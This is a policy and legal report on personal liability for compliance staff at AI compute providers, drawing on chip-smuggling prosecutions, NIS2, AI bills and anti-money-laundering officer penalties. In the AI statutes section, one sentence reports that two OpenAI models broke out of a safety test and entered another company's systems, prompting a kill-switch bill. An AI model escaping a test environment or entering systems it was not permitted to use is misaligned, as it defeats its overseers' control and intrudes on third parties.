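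Prosecutors in Tampa allege that four people used a company called Janford Realtor, which never handled any property, to buy chips for China. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) says that they exported 400 Nvidia A100 chips and that law enforcement stopped two more shipments. One of the four, Brian Raymond, owned the Alabama distributor that allegedly supplied the chips. Fortune (2025) found that Raymond's LinkedIn page also listed him as chief technology officer of Corvex, an AI cloud company, though Corvex disputed that he was an employee. None of the charges concerns renting out computing power.

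Two more cases followed in 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial* names Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips to ship through Thailand. The indictment identifies English as the chief executive of a Georgia distributor, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. On 1 October, authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian technology company, for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026).

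| Defendant | Position | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Wally Liaw | Co-founder, director and senior vice president, Super Micro | Pleaded not guilty; due in court 3 May 2027 |
| Steven Chang | General manager, Super Micro Taiwan | Charged; still at large |
| Willy Sun | Outside broker | Pleaded guilty; sentencing set for 8 September 2027 |
| Alan Hao Hsu | Owner, Hao Global | Pleaded guilty, as did the company |
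| Benlin Yuan | Chief executive, Virginia IT services company | Pleaded not guilty |
| Fanyue Gong | Owner, New York technology company | Pleaded not guilty |
| Brian Raymond | Owner and chief executive, Alabama distributor | Charged November 2025 |
| Hon Ning Ho, Cham Li | Controlled Janford Realtor | Charged November 2025 |
| Jing Chen | Alleged co-conspirator in the Tampa case | Charged November 2025 |
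| Tommy Shad English | Chief executive, Georgia distributor | Charged March 2026 |
| Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly | Alleged co-conspirators of English | Charged March 2026 |
| Greg Lui | Owner, Californian technology company | Charged October 2026 |

Hsu and Sun are the only individuals here whose guilty pleas are clearly on record. In December 2026, EconoTimes counted 14 defendants across five prosecutions and mentioned court judgments without saying which defendants they concerned, so the courts may have convicted others by then.

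Prosecutors outside the United States have started to bring such cases too. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including Super Micro employees and a senior Nvidia manager whom they called the "central figure". China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) describes this as the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. The case concerns 130 servers built around Nvidia's B300 chips, 74 of which allegedly reached China.

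None of the American defendants is described as a compliance officer, and prosecutors accuse all of them of taking part in a scheme rather than of careless checking. The cases show that the state will prosecute senior people at hardware companies when it has evidence of deliberate evasion. They give very little evidence of whether it would prosecute an honest manager who should have noticed the evasion but didn't.

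The range of conduct that can lead to a charge is also growing. EconoTimes reports that in one Los Angeles case the shipping papers named Malaysia or Singapore, and exports to those countries needed no licence at the time. In November 2026 the Commerce Department said that exports of advanced chips to both countries, and to Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, would need a licence unless the buyer was headquartered in the United States.

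### A temporary ban under the EU's NIS2 directive

NIS2, the European Union's 2022 cybersecurity directive, explicitly covers cloud computing providers and data-centre operators. It aims to protect networks from attack and doesn't regulate the AI models customers train. It is relevant here because it places duties on the people who run these companies and doesn't require proof that they intended harm.

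Article 20 requires each company's management body to approve its security measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Member states must ensure that managers "can be held liable" when the company breaches its security duties. Managers must also take training so that they can judge the risks. A chief executive who delegated everything to the security team and never checked its work would breach the duty to oversee.

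Article 32 applies to "essential" entities, which include large cloud and data-centre operators. If an order to fix a fault has no effect, the national authority sets the company a deadline. If the company misses it, the authority can suspend a certificate or authorisation for the service, or ask for a temporary ban on anyone who runs the company as chief executive or legal representative. Depending on national law, a court or another body may decide on the ban. The ban covers management of that company only and ends once the company has done what the authority asked.

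A ban of this kind puts pressure on a company that is still breaking the rules. It would work against a provider that refused to set up licence checks, because the executive could end the ban by setting them up. It would do much less about a provider that had hosted one unlicensed run and stopped, because there would be nothing left to fix. Article 32 also requires member states to ensure that people with authority over the company can be held liable for breaching their own duties, and it leaves the details to national law.

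Germany's version of the directive came into force in December 2025. Under section 38 of the revised Act on the Federal Office for Information Security, managers must implement the security measures, supervise them and attend regular training. A manager who culpably fails to do so owes damages to the company under ordinary company law. The company may prefer not to sue its own chief executive, and directors' insurance may cover some of the damages. Such compensation falls outside personal liability as the term is used here. The company itself can also be fined, and the directive requires the maximum fine to be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

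### China fines the responsible staff and Hong Kong does not

Chinese law routinely pairs a fine on the company with a smaller one on the people in charge. Under the Cybersecurity Law, as amended from 1 January 2026, a network operator that neglects its security duties can be fined, and so can the "directly responsible" managers and other staff. The fines rise with the damage. In the most serious cases, where critical infrastructure loses its main functions, the company pays between 2 million and 10 million yuan and each responsible person pays between 200,000 and 1 million yuan (about $140,000). The Personal Information Protection Law also allows temporary bans on serving as a director or senior manager.

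The regulator has used these powers against well-known executives. In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan for breaches of data law, and fined its chairman, Cheng Wei, and its president, Liu Qing, 1 million yuan each. Given their wealth, being publicly named may well have hurt them more than the fines.

The phrase "directly responsible" is flexible enough that the regulator can choose the person after the event, by looking at who actually made the decision. In the undersized licence case, staff would not know in advance which of them might have to pay.

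Hong Kong's Protection of Critical Infrastructures (Computer Systems) Ordinance, by contrast, imposes fines only on organisations. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers designated operators in eight sectors, including information technology. An operator must set up a security unit under a qualified employee, assess its risks and report incidents. The maximum fines for failing to do so range from HK$300,000 to HK$5 million (about $640,000), with further daily fines for some continuing offences. The head of the security unit faces no personal penalty for doing the job poorly. An employee who forged a document or lied to an investigator could still face prosecution under the general criminal law.

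### The security chiefs of Uber and SolarWinds

No American compliance officer seems to have faced trial over a customer's use of cloud computing. The closest cases involve the heads of security at two technology companies.

In 2016, hackers took data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers. Joseph Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, was then helping Uber answer a Federal Trade Commission investigation into an earlier breach. Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme for rewarding people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Nobody told the commission about the new breach. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's proceedings and of concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge imposed three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An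 appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

The jury convicted Sullivan of hiding the breach from an agency that was already asking questions, not of letting the hackers in. The same kind of law would apply today to a compliance officer who discovered an illegal customer and then misled a federal investigator about it, whether or not a training licence was involved.

The SolarWinds case came closer to punishing weak controls. Hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's software updates and used it to reach government agencies and large firms, in a breach that came to light in 2020. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It was the commission's first action against an individual in that job, according to Frantz Ward's *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026). The commission alleged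 that a public statement described much better security than the company had, and that Brown's own internal presentations showed the gap.

In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the case but allowed the fraud claims about that public statement to go ahead, so the surviving accusation was again one of misleading people. The commission dropped the remaining claims in November 2025. No court decided whether Brown had done anything wrong, so the case sets little precedent for punishing a security chief.

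The commission used Brown's own frank presentations as evidence, and an engineer at a provider who put a suspicion in an email would run the same risk.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Many large US companies, including Amazon and Nvidia, are incorporated in Delaware, and Delaware's courts set the duties their directors and officers owe. Under a 1996 decision known as *Caremark*, directors can be personally liable if they made no attempt to set up a system for reporting serious legal risks to them, or if they had one and consciously ignored it. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company.

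Suits against directors for poor oversight are hard to win. Frantz Ward describes one against the board of SolarWinds, which had assigned cybersecurity to two committees. They met and discussed the risk but did not report to the full board before the attack. The court dismissed the case in 2022 because the failure to report did not amount to bad faith. In 2025 the same court let a claim proceed against the board of a drug company that had no committee overseeing compliance with Food and Drug Administration rules and no procedure for passing the agency's warning letters to directors. The company had accumulated violations for five years before it went bankrupt.

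Until 2023 it was unclear whether this duty applied to officers, the executives who run a company day to day. In a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery decided that it does. Officers must gather information about risks in their own area and report serious warning signs upwards. A chief executive's area is the entire company, while a compliance officer's is narrower. If a warning sign is grave enough, officers must report it even when it concerns another department. To hold an officer liable, shareholders must show bad faith, as they must for directors. In practice, this means showing that the officer knew of the problem and deliberately did nothing.

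If training licences existed, the operations engineers who noticed an undeclared run would usually be too junior to be officers, but the head of the cloud business would be senior enough. An executive at that level who suppressed the engineers' warning could be liable to the company under current law. An executive who received no warning because the reporting system existed but worked poorly probably could not be. The rule therefore gives boards a reason to have a reporting system, but not much reason to have a good one. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that a new compliance officer would report to both the chief executive and the board, according to a summary published by EconoTimes. The SolarWinds committees lacked that kind of direct line to the board.

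An insurer may pay any money owed. In 2021, Boeing's directors settled an oversight suit over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

### AI statutes and bills

The laws discussed so far were written for other purposes. Laws written specifically for frontier AI have put the duties on developers and the penalties on companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of them must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the developer. The Act's provisions on individuals mainly protect them, by barring developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic risk.

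New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets fines on large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It doesn't require compute providers to check anything when they rent out chips. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also concerns large developers. Its main addition is an annual independent audit from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

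An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have put duties on compute providers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, a month after the legislature passed it. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator of a large computing cluster would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to repeat the assessment each time the customer came back, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly. The bill did not require customers to hold a licence, but these duties included most of what a licence check would need.

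The bill defined a large cluster as one capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed would take 100,000 of the chips in the earlier hypothetical order, so an order for 20,000 would have counted only if those chips were part of a bigger connected cluster.

The operator would have owed at most $50,000 for a first breach of these duties and $100,000 for a later one, up to $10 million for a related series. If the authority discovered one violation in five, the expected fine would have been at most $10,000 for a first breach and $2 million for a related series, against a profit of $27 million on the order. The fine alone would not have deterred an operator tempted by the deal, though a court could also have ordered it to comply.

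Early versions of SB 1047 would also have reached individuals, by requiring a developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify the company's compliance under penalty of perjury. An executive who knowingly signed a false certificate could have gone to prison. Critics in the industry objected that engineers might be prosecuted for honest mistakes about an uncertain technology, although perjury requires knowingly making a false statement. In August 2024 the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced the perjury provision with civil penalties. The certificate applied to developers, not to the operators of clusters, but a provider's chief executive could sign a similar one stating that the company had checked a licence for every run above the threshold.

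The federal frontier AI bills also focus on companies and their models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a government testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after two OpenAI models broke out of a safety test and entered another company's systems. According to Frantz Ward, the Department of Homeland Security could order a model to be shut down, slowed or suspended during a loss of control. Data-centre staff might have to carry out such an order, and the final text would determine whether they could be punished for refusing. Of the bills discussed here, the Remote Access Security Act most clearly exposes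 a provider's staff to prison, through existing export penalties.

### Treaty drafts

Published drafts of an international agreement would reach individuals less directly, because treaties bind states. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group that wants governments to halt frontier AI development. Each member state would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into registered facilities that inspectors could watch.

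The lower limit would affect far more people than a licence for frontier training, which at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would involve perhaps a few dozen managers worldwide. A cluster slightly larger than 16 H100s fits in a few server racks, and many universities and small firms own one, so the manager of a university computer room could have duties under this draft. The draft places its main duties on governments and sets no fine or prison term for data-centre managers, so each state would have to decide in its own law whom to punish and what must be proved.

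## When have anti-money-laundering officers been made to pay personally?

A bank's anti-money-laundering officers do much the same work as somebody checking a training licence. They must find out who a customer is, notice anything suspicious, and stop business that their colleagues want. For more than a decade, US authorities have fined some of these officers, and suspended or banned a few, over crimes committed by customers or agents. Almost every case ended in a settlement, so judges have rarely had to decide how much the law expects of an individual officer.

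### The duty to run a programme and report suspicions

The main US law against money laundering is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which covers casinos, brokers, insurers and money-transfer companies as well as banks. *Anti-Money Laundering Enforcement* (Levin, Hogan and Kaplan-Marans, 2016) lists the five parts of the programme a firm must have under the Act: written internal policies, an officer to run the programme, staff training, independent tests of the system, and customer checks in proportion to the risk.

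Firms must also file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. A money-transfer company, for example, must report transactions of $2,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that somebody is using its service for crime. It must file within 30 days of detecting the relevant facts. A firm can break this rule without suspecting anything, if facts in its files should have made it suspicious. Filing a report doesn't stop the customer from using the service, so the firm has to decide separately whether to close the account.

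FinCEN can fine an individual for a "wilful" violation, a term with an unusually broad meaning in civil cases. Levin and colleagues explain that reckless disregard or wilful blindness is enough, and that FinCEN need not show that the person knew the conduct was illegal. This standard is recklessness rather than wilfulness on the scale of fault standards used earlier. There is no strict liability. Penalties for negligence run only from $500 to $50,000, so FinCEN almost always alleges wilfulness.

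Brokers and their staff also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded watchdog. Its rules require brokers to have a programme that can reasonably be expected to detect suspicious transactions, so FINRA can punish an officer for a poorly designed system without alleging recklessness.

### Thomas Haider and the 49 outlets

MoneyGram lets people send cash between its outlets, which are independent businesses such as convenience stores and internet cafés. In the 2000s, fraudsters used it to collect money from victims, many of them elderly. According to FinCEN, they told victims by phone or letter that they had won a lottery or were guaranteed a loan, then asked for taxes or fees in advance. Some outlets were complicit in the fraud.

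Thomas Haider was MoneyGram's chief compliance officer from 2003 to May 2008. He supervised both the fraud department, which collected victims' complaints, and the department that filed suspicious activity reports. According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Sues Thomas E. Haider*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Haider learned in 2004 that the Toronto police considered one outlet "dirty". The fraud department listed that outlet among the worst in each of the next three years and proposed closing it in 2007, but it was still open when Haider left.

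*Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, gives the fullest account of what Haider later admitted. In 2006 and 2007, fraud staff proposed a policy for disciplining or terminating high-risk outlets, and Haider had a draft by March 2007. The sales department objected, and MoneyGram did not adopt the policy while Haider worked there.

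In April 2007, the fraud department recommended closing specific outlets in Canada. Its director sent Haider and other senior managers spreadsheets on 49 of them, covering the six months to February 2007. The 49 outlets accounted for about 58 per cent of all reported fraud on transfers to Canada. Four belonged to James Ugoh and together had 150 fraud reports and more than $300,000 in losses. Ugoh later pleaded guilty to fraud-related crimes and admitted that almost all the money his outlets received came from fraud. Haider had the final say over closing outlets, but he left the vast majority of the 49 open after the sales department objected.

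By April 2007, Haider also knew that the fraud department was counting complaints against each outlet. He organised the work so that the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports generally did not receive those counts. The analysts therefore never reported many outlets with a disproportionate number of complaints, and some of those outlets' owners got permission to open more.

In November 2012 MoneyGram admitted wilfully failing to run an effective anti-money-laundering programme and forfeited $100 million under a deferred prosecution agreement. FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider in December 2014. The government sued him the same day to collect the penalty and bar him from any financial institution for a period of years. The complaint quoted Haider as saying "the buck stops with me" when asked who was responsible for failing to close one suspect outlet.

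The law allowed a much larger penalty, up to $25,000 for each day without an effective programme and another $25,000 for each missing report. Because of the time limit for bringing claims, FinCEN counted only Haider's last 190 days, which alone allowed a penalty of up to $4.75 million. It also alleged more than 40 missing reports, enough on their own to support the $1 million. The 190 days began seven months after the spreadsheets arrived, so the penalty was for letting existing failures continue.

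### What the 2016 ruling decided

Haider asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the provision requiring a programme applies to "each financial institution" and does not mention individuals. Another section of the Act, on reporting suspicious transactions, expressly includes directors, officers and employees. Haider's lawyers reasoned that Congress would have used the same words if it had wanted to make individuals responsible for the programme.

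In January 2016, Judge David Doty of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled in *U.S. Department of the Treasury v. Thomas E. Haider* (2016) that a person who designed and oversaw a firm's anti-money-laundering programme could be liable for its failure. He relied on the Bank Secrecy Act's general penalty clause, which lets the Treasury penalise a firm and any "partner, director, officer, or employee" who wilfully violates any part of the Act except two listed sections. The duty to maintain a programme is not one of those exceptions. Crowell & Moring's *Former Chief Compliance Officer Can Be Held Personally Liable for AML Violations* (2016) describes the decision as apparently the first on this question.

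Judge Doty was assuming that the government's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage. Haider would still have had a trial, where the court would examine the evidence afresh, before FinCEN could collect anything. Doty also left some of Haider's complaints for later. Haider alleged that FinCEN's director was biased because of earlier work on the MoneyGram matter. He also alleged that officials had leaked the investigation to the press, which led his next employer to fire him before any court had considered the evidence.

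Haider settled before trial in May 2017. He agreed to pay $250,000, a quarter of the original penalty, and to stay out of compliance work at money-transfer companies for three years. The government had wanted to ban him from all financial institutions.

Haider accepted responsibility in the settlement but also issued a defence, reported in Reuters' *Former MoneyGram executive settles closely watched U.S. money laundering case* (2017). Haider said that the sales division had blocked the fraud department's proposals. Haider also said that state regulators had audited the anti-money-laundering programme more than three dozen times, and that they and outside consultants had found it satisfactory. The first point is weak, since Haider admitted having the power to overrule the sales division. The audits are a better defence, but their value depends on whether the auditors saw the complaint counts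 that Haider's own analysts did not get, which a trial might have established.

### Seven other cases

FinCEN first penalised a bank compliance officer, Michael LaFontaine of U.S. Bank, in March 2020, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer*. The table below includes his case and starts with Haider's for comparison. In the table, "recklessness" refers to FinCEN's broad civil meaning of wilfulness.

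| Person and role | Conduct | Fault standard | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Haider, chief compliance officer, MoneyGram | Left suspected fraud outlets open and kept complaint counts from analysts | Recklessness | $250,000 and a three-year ban (2017) |
| Michael LaFontaine, chief operational risk officer, U.S. Bank | Left a cap on alerts in place and the team short of staff, despite warnings | Recklessness | $450,000 (2020) |
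| Harold Crawford, global anti-money-laundering compliance officer, Brown Brothers Harriman | Ran a programme that did not properly monitor suspicious trades in very cheap shares | Close to reasonable steps | $25,000 and a one-month suspension (2014) |
| Linda Busby, anti-money-laundering compliance officer, Raymond James & Associates | Did not ensure that the firm carried out required reviews of foreign institutions | Close to reasonable steps | $25,000 and a three-month suspension (2016) |
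| Gyanendra Asre, compliance officer, New York State Employees Federal Credit Union | Brought in high-risk business, including Asre's own, without proper checks | Recklessness | $100,000 and a five-year ban (2024) |
| Samuel Lim, chief compliance officer, Binance | Helped the exchange to evade US rules | Wilfulness | $1.5 million (2023) |
| Steven Smith, money laundering reporting officer, Sonali Bank UK | Did not monitor the bank's controls properly | Negligence | £17,900 and a ban from compliance roles (2016) |
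| Mohammad Ataur Rahman Prodhan, chief executive, Sonali Bank UK | Allowed a "culture of non-compliance" among staff | Reasonable steps | Public censure, after a proposed fine of £76,400 |

LaFontaine's case is the closest to Haider's. U.S. Bank used software that flagged suspicious transactions for staff to examine. The bank capped the number of alerts the software could produce, rather than examining everything above a chosen level of risk, so a suspicious transaction could go unexamined because the cap had been reached. Staff tested samples of transactions from just below the cut-off and found many that should have been reported. In 2012, the bank stopped the tests but kept the cap.

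Staff told LaFontaine about the cap from 2009 onwards. They also warned that a team of about 30 investigators, at a bank with more than $340 billion in assets, was "stretched dangerously thin". In 2013, two newly hired compliance officers prepared a presentation for the chief executive that listed the cap among the bank's most serious problems. LaFontaine read it before the meeting but did not raise the issue with the chief executive. The bank began to fix the programme only in May 2014, after one of the officers bypassed LaFontaine and went to the chief risk officer. FinCEN also said that bank supervisors had warned U.S. Bank several times about such caps, and that FinCEN had publicly penalised other banks for using them.

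Some specialists objected that FinCEN had picked the wrong person, according to ACFCS, an association of financial crime specialists. They argued that, technically, only the designated anti-money-laundering officer and the board are responsible for gaps in a bank's programme. LaFontaine was senior to the designated officer and not on the board. The Haider ruling suggests he could be liable anyway, because the penalty clause covers any officer or employee. But one trial court's decision does not bind other trial courts, and LaFontaine settled, so no court ruled on the objection in his case.

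Lim and Asre belong with the chip smugglers rather than with careless supervisors, because either could have avoided punishment by not taking part in the wrongdoing. Lim acknowledged in internal messages that some customers of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, were there for crime. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, accused Lim of aiding Binance's violations and helping it evade the rules. Asre was supposed to guard a small credit union for public employees against money laundering while he ran a money-transfer business that used it.

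Binance is also a rare case in which the chief executive was punished more severely than the compliance officer. Changpeng Zhao pleaded guilty in November 2023 to failing to maintain an effective programme and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. As of December 2016, according to Levin and colleagues, neither FinCEN nor the Department of Justice had brought criminal charges against a compliance officer under the Act.

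### Authority, warning and inaction

Haider and LaFontaine each had the power to fix a problem, received specific warnings about it, and did not act. A conscientious compliance officer would have little to fear if regulators punished only officers who met all three conditions, but the smaller cases do not fit them as well.

FINRA alleged that Crawford knew people were trading anonymously through Brown Brothers Harriman, a New York investment firm, and that some might be trading on inside information. The firm had handled at least six billion low-priced shares, many of them for customers of foreign banks in secrecy havens. Crawford eventually recommended that the firm give up some of this business. It did not, and FINRA still punished Crawford. In Financial Advisor's *Brown Brothers To Pay $8M Fine For Money Laundering Violations*, Crawford complains that FINRA disregarded other steps, such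 as dropping "certain problematic" clients. Crawford neither admitted nor denied the charges.

Raymond James, a brokerage group, had grown quickly between 2006 and 2014, and its anti-money-laundering checks were a patchwork spread across several departments. FINRA itself noted that Busby had no control over the people in other departments who handled this work. Levin and colleagues contrast Busby's case with those of Haider and Crawford, who allegedly knew of the misconduct directly. FINRA did identify one task that was Busby's own, which was ensuring that the firm carried out risk reviews of foreign financial institutions. Private Banker International quotes its finding that Busby failed to do so. Busby therefore bore some personal fault, but the failure was much less serious than leaving 49 known fraud outlets open.

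Smith ran a small, understaffed department at Sonali Bank UK, the British arm of a Bangladeshi bank, where employees saw little need to obey the rules. MoneyAge's *FCA issues final notice to former bank CEO for money laundering failings* reports the Financial Conduct Authority's finding that Prodhan, the chief executive, had failed to manage Smith's function and to make clear who was responsible for overseeing the branches. Prodhan had more power than Smith to fix these problems, but had moved to Bangladesh, where the authority saw no prospect of collecting a fine, so it settled for a public censure. Smith paid a £17,900 fine and was barred from doing the same job elsewhere.

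Having little authority therefore seems to reduce an officer's penalty but not remove it. The officers with the least authority paid tens of thousands of dollars or pounds, while Haider and LaFontaine paid hundreds of thousands. Even so, Haider's $250,000 was only 0.25 per cent of MoneyGram's forfeiture, and LaFontaine's $450,000 was only 0.07 per cent of the $613 million that U.S. Bank paid. The damage to an officer's career may matter more than the penalty; Busby, for example, retired from compliance after the settlement.

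Settlements are imperfect evidence, since the two sides negotiate their contents and an officer may sign because a trial would cost more than the fine. Cases that regulators investigated and dropped also rarely become public. There may be many officers without power who were never charged.

Regulators sometimes penalise executives senior to the compliance officer. In October 2016, the Securities and Exchange Commission settled with Lia Yaffar-Pena, chief executive of a brokerage in Miami. Over ten years, 23 foreigners had traded more than $23 million in securities through an affiliate's account, and the firm had never checked who they were. The commission alleged that Yaffar-Pena knew about the account and did nothing. It imposed a $50,000 penalty and a one-year suspension from supervisory work, reasoning that a chief executive is ultimately responsible for the anti-money-laundering programme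 and for supervising the compliance officer.

### Scapegoats, and the rules proposed to protect them

Critics say that punishing compliance officers lets regulators look tough while the people who profited from the misconduct go free. Levin and colleagues point out that the officers in these cases typically had little or no part in the crime and gained nothing from it. At MoneyGram, a salesperson could argue for keeping a fraudulent outlet open without facing any penalty, while the officer who gave in paid $250,000.

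*Personal liability or talent drain?* (2016), an article in ACAMS Today, the magazine of a professional association for anti-money-laundering specialists, compares the trend towards personal liability to a witch hunt and warns that capable people are leaving. It cites two Thomson Reuters surveys. In one, 59 per cent of compliance officers expected personal liability to increase, and in the other, 67 per cent of respondents expected the focus on accountability to affect the recruitment and retention of skilled senior staff. The respondents had an interest in the outcome, and their predictions do not show how many people actually left. Fear of punishment might also change whom the remaining officers report or refuse, but that is a separate empirical question.

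Jamal El-Hindi, FinCEN's acting director in 2017, took the opposite view, saying that punishing Haider protected the reputation of thousands of capable officers by showing that the profession does not tolerate such behaviour. His argument is persuasive for an officer who sat on evidence for years, but less so for Busby.

The Securities and Exchange Commission tried to calm the profession by saying when it charges compliance officers. In a speech in November 2015, its enforcement director, Andrew Ceresney, gave three situations:

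- The officer took part in misconduct unrelated to the compliance job.
- The officer obstructed or misled the commission's staff.
- The officer showed "a wholesale failure" to carry out the job.

Taking part and obstruction are easy to recognise, and an honest officer can avoid both. "Wholesale failure" is much vaguer. An officer who did nothing for five years would qualify, but it is unclear whether one who built nine parts of a system and neglected the tenth would too.

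The New York City Bar Association tried to make the phrase more precise in June 2021. Under its framework, the commission would consider whether the officer made a good-faith effort, whether the failure concerned a central part of the compliance programme, whether it lasted long enough to give the officer several chances to correct it, and whether the commission had issued rules or guidance on the point. Poor resources, an unhelpful company structure or voluntary disclosure would count in the officer's favour.

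The National Society of Compliance Professionals published a framework in January 2022 that puts more emphasis on the firm. It asks whether the officer had real authority or only a title, whether leaders provided enough staff and support, whether the officer reported the problem to management, and how management responded. There would be little case for punishing an officer who reported a problem to managers who then ignored it.

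Haider would have done badly under either framework, because he had the authority, a great deal of evidence and more than a year after the spreadsheets to act on it. Busby would have had a strong argument under the society's questions, because FINRA itself accepted that other departments were outside Busby's control. Crawford could have pointed to the recommendation that the firm ignored, and Smith to the chief executive's failings. A regulator might reply to Smith that an officer without enough staff has a duty to say so forcefully.

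Neither framework binds anyone, and both were written mainly with the Securities and Exchange Commission in mind. They have had some influence. In 2022, commissioner Hester Peirce publicly worked through the City Bar's questions to explain why she supported charging a compliance officer at an investment adviser. But FinCEN brought the actions against Haider and LaFontaine, and an officer who answers to four or five agencies can take only limited reassurance from one agency's promise of restraint.

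In 2015, New York's banking regulator proposed that the senior compliance officer at each firm certify every year that its monitoring met the state's standards, with criminal penalties for an incorrect or false certificate. After the industry protested, the final rule of June 2016 dropped the criminal penalties and allowed the board or another responsible senior officer to certify instead. The certificate can therefore be signed by someone with more power over the budget than the compliance officer.

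An officer whom managers overrule can also report outside the firm. FinCEN now runs a whistleblower programme that may give an award to a person whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. None of the frameworks would require the officer to report, but the option weakens the claim that an officer in Crawford's position could only give advice and wait.

### Large penalties in 2026, but on firms

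In 2026 US authorities imposed some of their largest ever penalties for weak anti-money-laundering programmes. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) describes an $80 million penalty on the broker Canaccord Genuity in March, which was then the largest for a broker. In August FinCEN set a new record with a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services, the Swiss bank's American brokerage.

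UBS had paid $14.5 million in 2018, partly over poor monitoring of foreign currency transfers, and had assured FinCEN that it would soon fix the problem. It did not fix it, and did not tell FinCEN that it hadn't. It went on to handle more than 50,000 such transfers, worth over $10 billion, without proper monitoring.

Two larger penalties followed in October. *American Express hit with $350M penalty for lax BSA/AML compliance program* (Jaeger, 2026) reports that American Express was penalised $350 million over its compliance programme by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Bank of America's penalty came a few days later. The bank admitted wilfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act and failing to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, according to *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML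 and Sanctions* (2026). FinCEN's penalty was $1.2 billion, of which $750 million was credit for a separate penalty from the Comptroller, according to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*. The rest of the $1.21 billion total was an $11.6 million sanctions settlement.

As of early December 2026, no individual appears to have been penalized alongside any of these three actions. FinCEN's announcement on UBS mentions no action against an employee, although somebody at the firm presumably knew that it had promised to fix the monitoring and had not done so.

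Individuals at UBS or Bank of America could still be penalised. FinCEN penalised LaFontaine two years after it penalised U.S. Bank, and Haider two years after MoneyGram's settlement. On the same timetable, actions against individuals at UBS or Bank of America would come in 2028. Still, billion-dollar payments by firms are now more common than payments of any size by compliance officers.

The authorities still pursue some individuals. In June 2026, the Comptroller banned two former bank executives from the industry, according to Traders Union's *OCC issues June enforcement actions, ends Bank of America order*. Those cases concerned lending, data handling and bank management rather than money laundering.

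### Haider's position at a compute provider

Several facts of the Haider case could recur almost unchanged at a company that rents out AI chips. The clearest is the separation of information, which also let the undersized licence go unnoticed in the earlier example. A compliance officer who kept licences and chip orders apart, knowing that comparing them would expose a run too large for its licence, would be in much the same position as Haider. An officer who had never thought of comparing them would be closer to Busby.

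Pressure from sales would probably be stronger at a compute provider. MoneyGram risked losing 49 small outlets out of a worldwide network, whereas one hypothetical order for a frontier training run was worth $108 million. The compliance officer might also have less power to refuse business. If the head of the cloud business could overrule a refusal, an executive who did so would have the authority that made Haider liable.

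LaFontaine's alert cap also has a likely equivalent at a compute provider. Software that flagged workloads resembling undeclared training would produce false alarms, and the provider could raise the cut-off until its staff could handle the number of alerts. If engineers then warned that real cases were being missed, the responsible manager would be in LaFontaine's position.

The evidence would be different. Thousands of fraud victims complained to MoneyGram, and their complaints could be counted by outlet. An unlicensed training run has no victim who calls the provider while it is going on, so any warning would have to come from the provider's own records or staff. Haider also had years to respond. A training run may last 90 days, so an officer might receive only one warning and have only weeks to decide whether to cut off a customer who might be innocent. The City Bar's question about repeated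 chances to correct a failure would often favour that officer, even if the single missed chance mattered a great deal.

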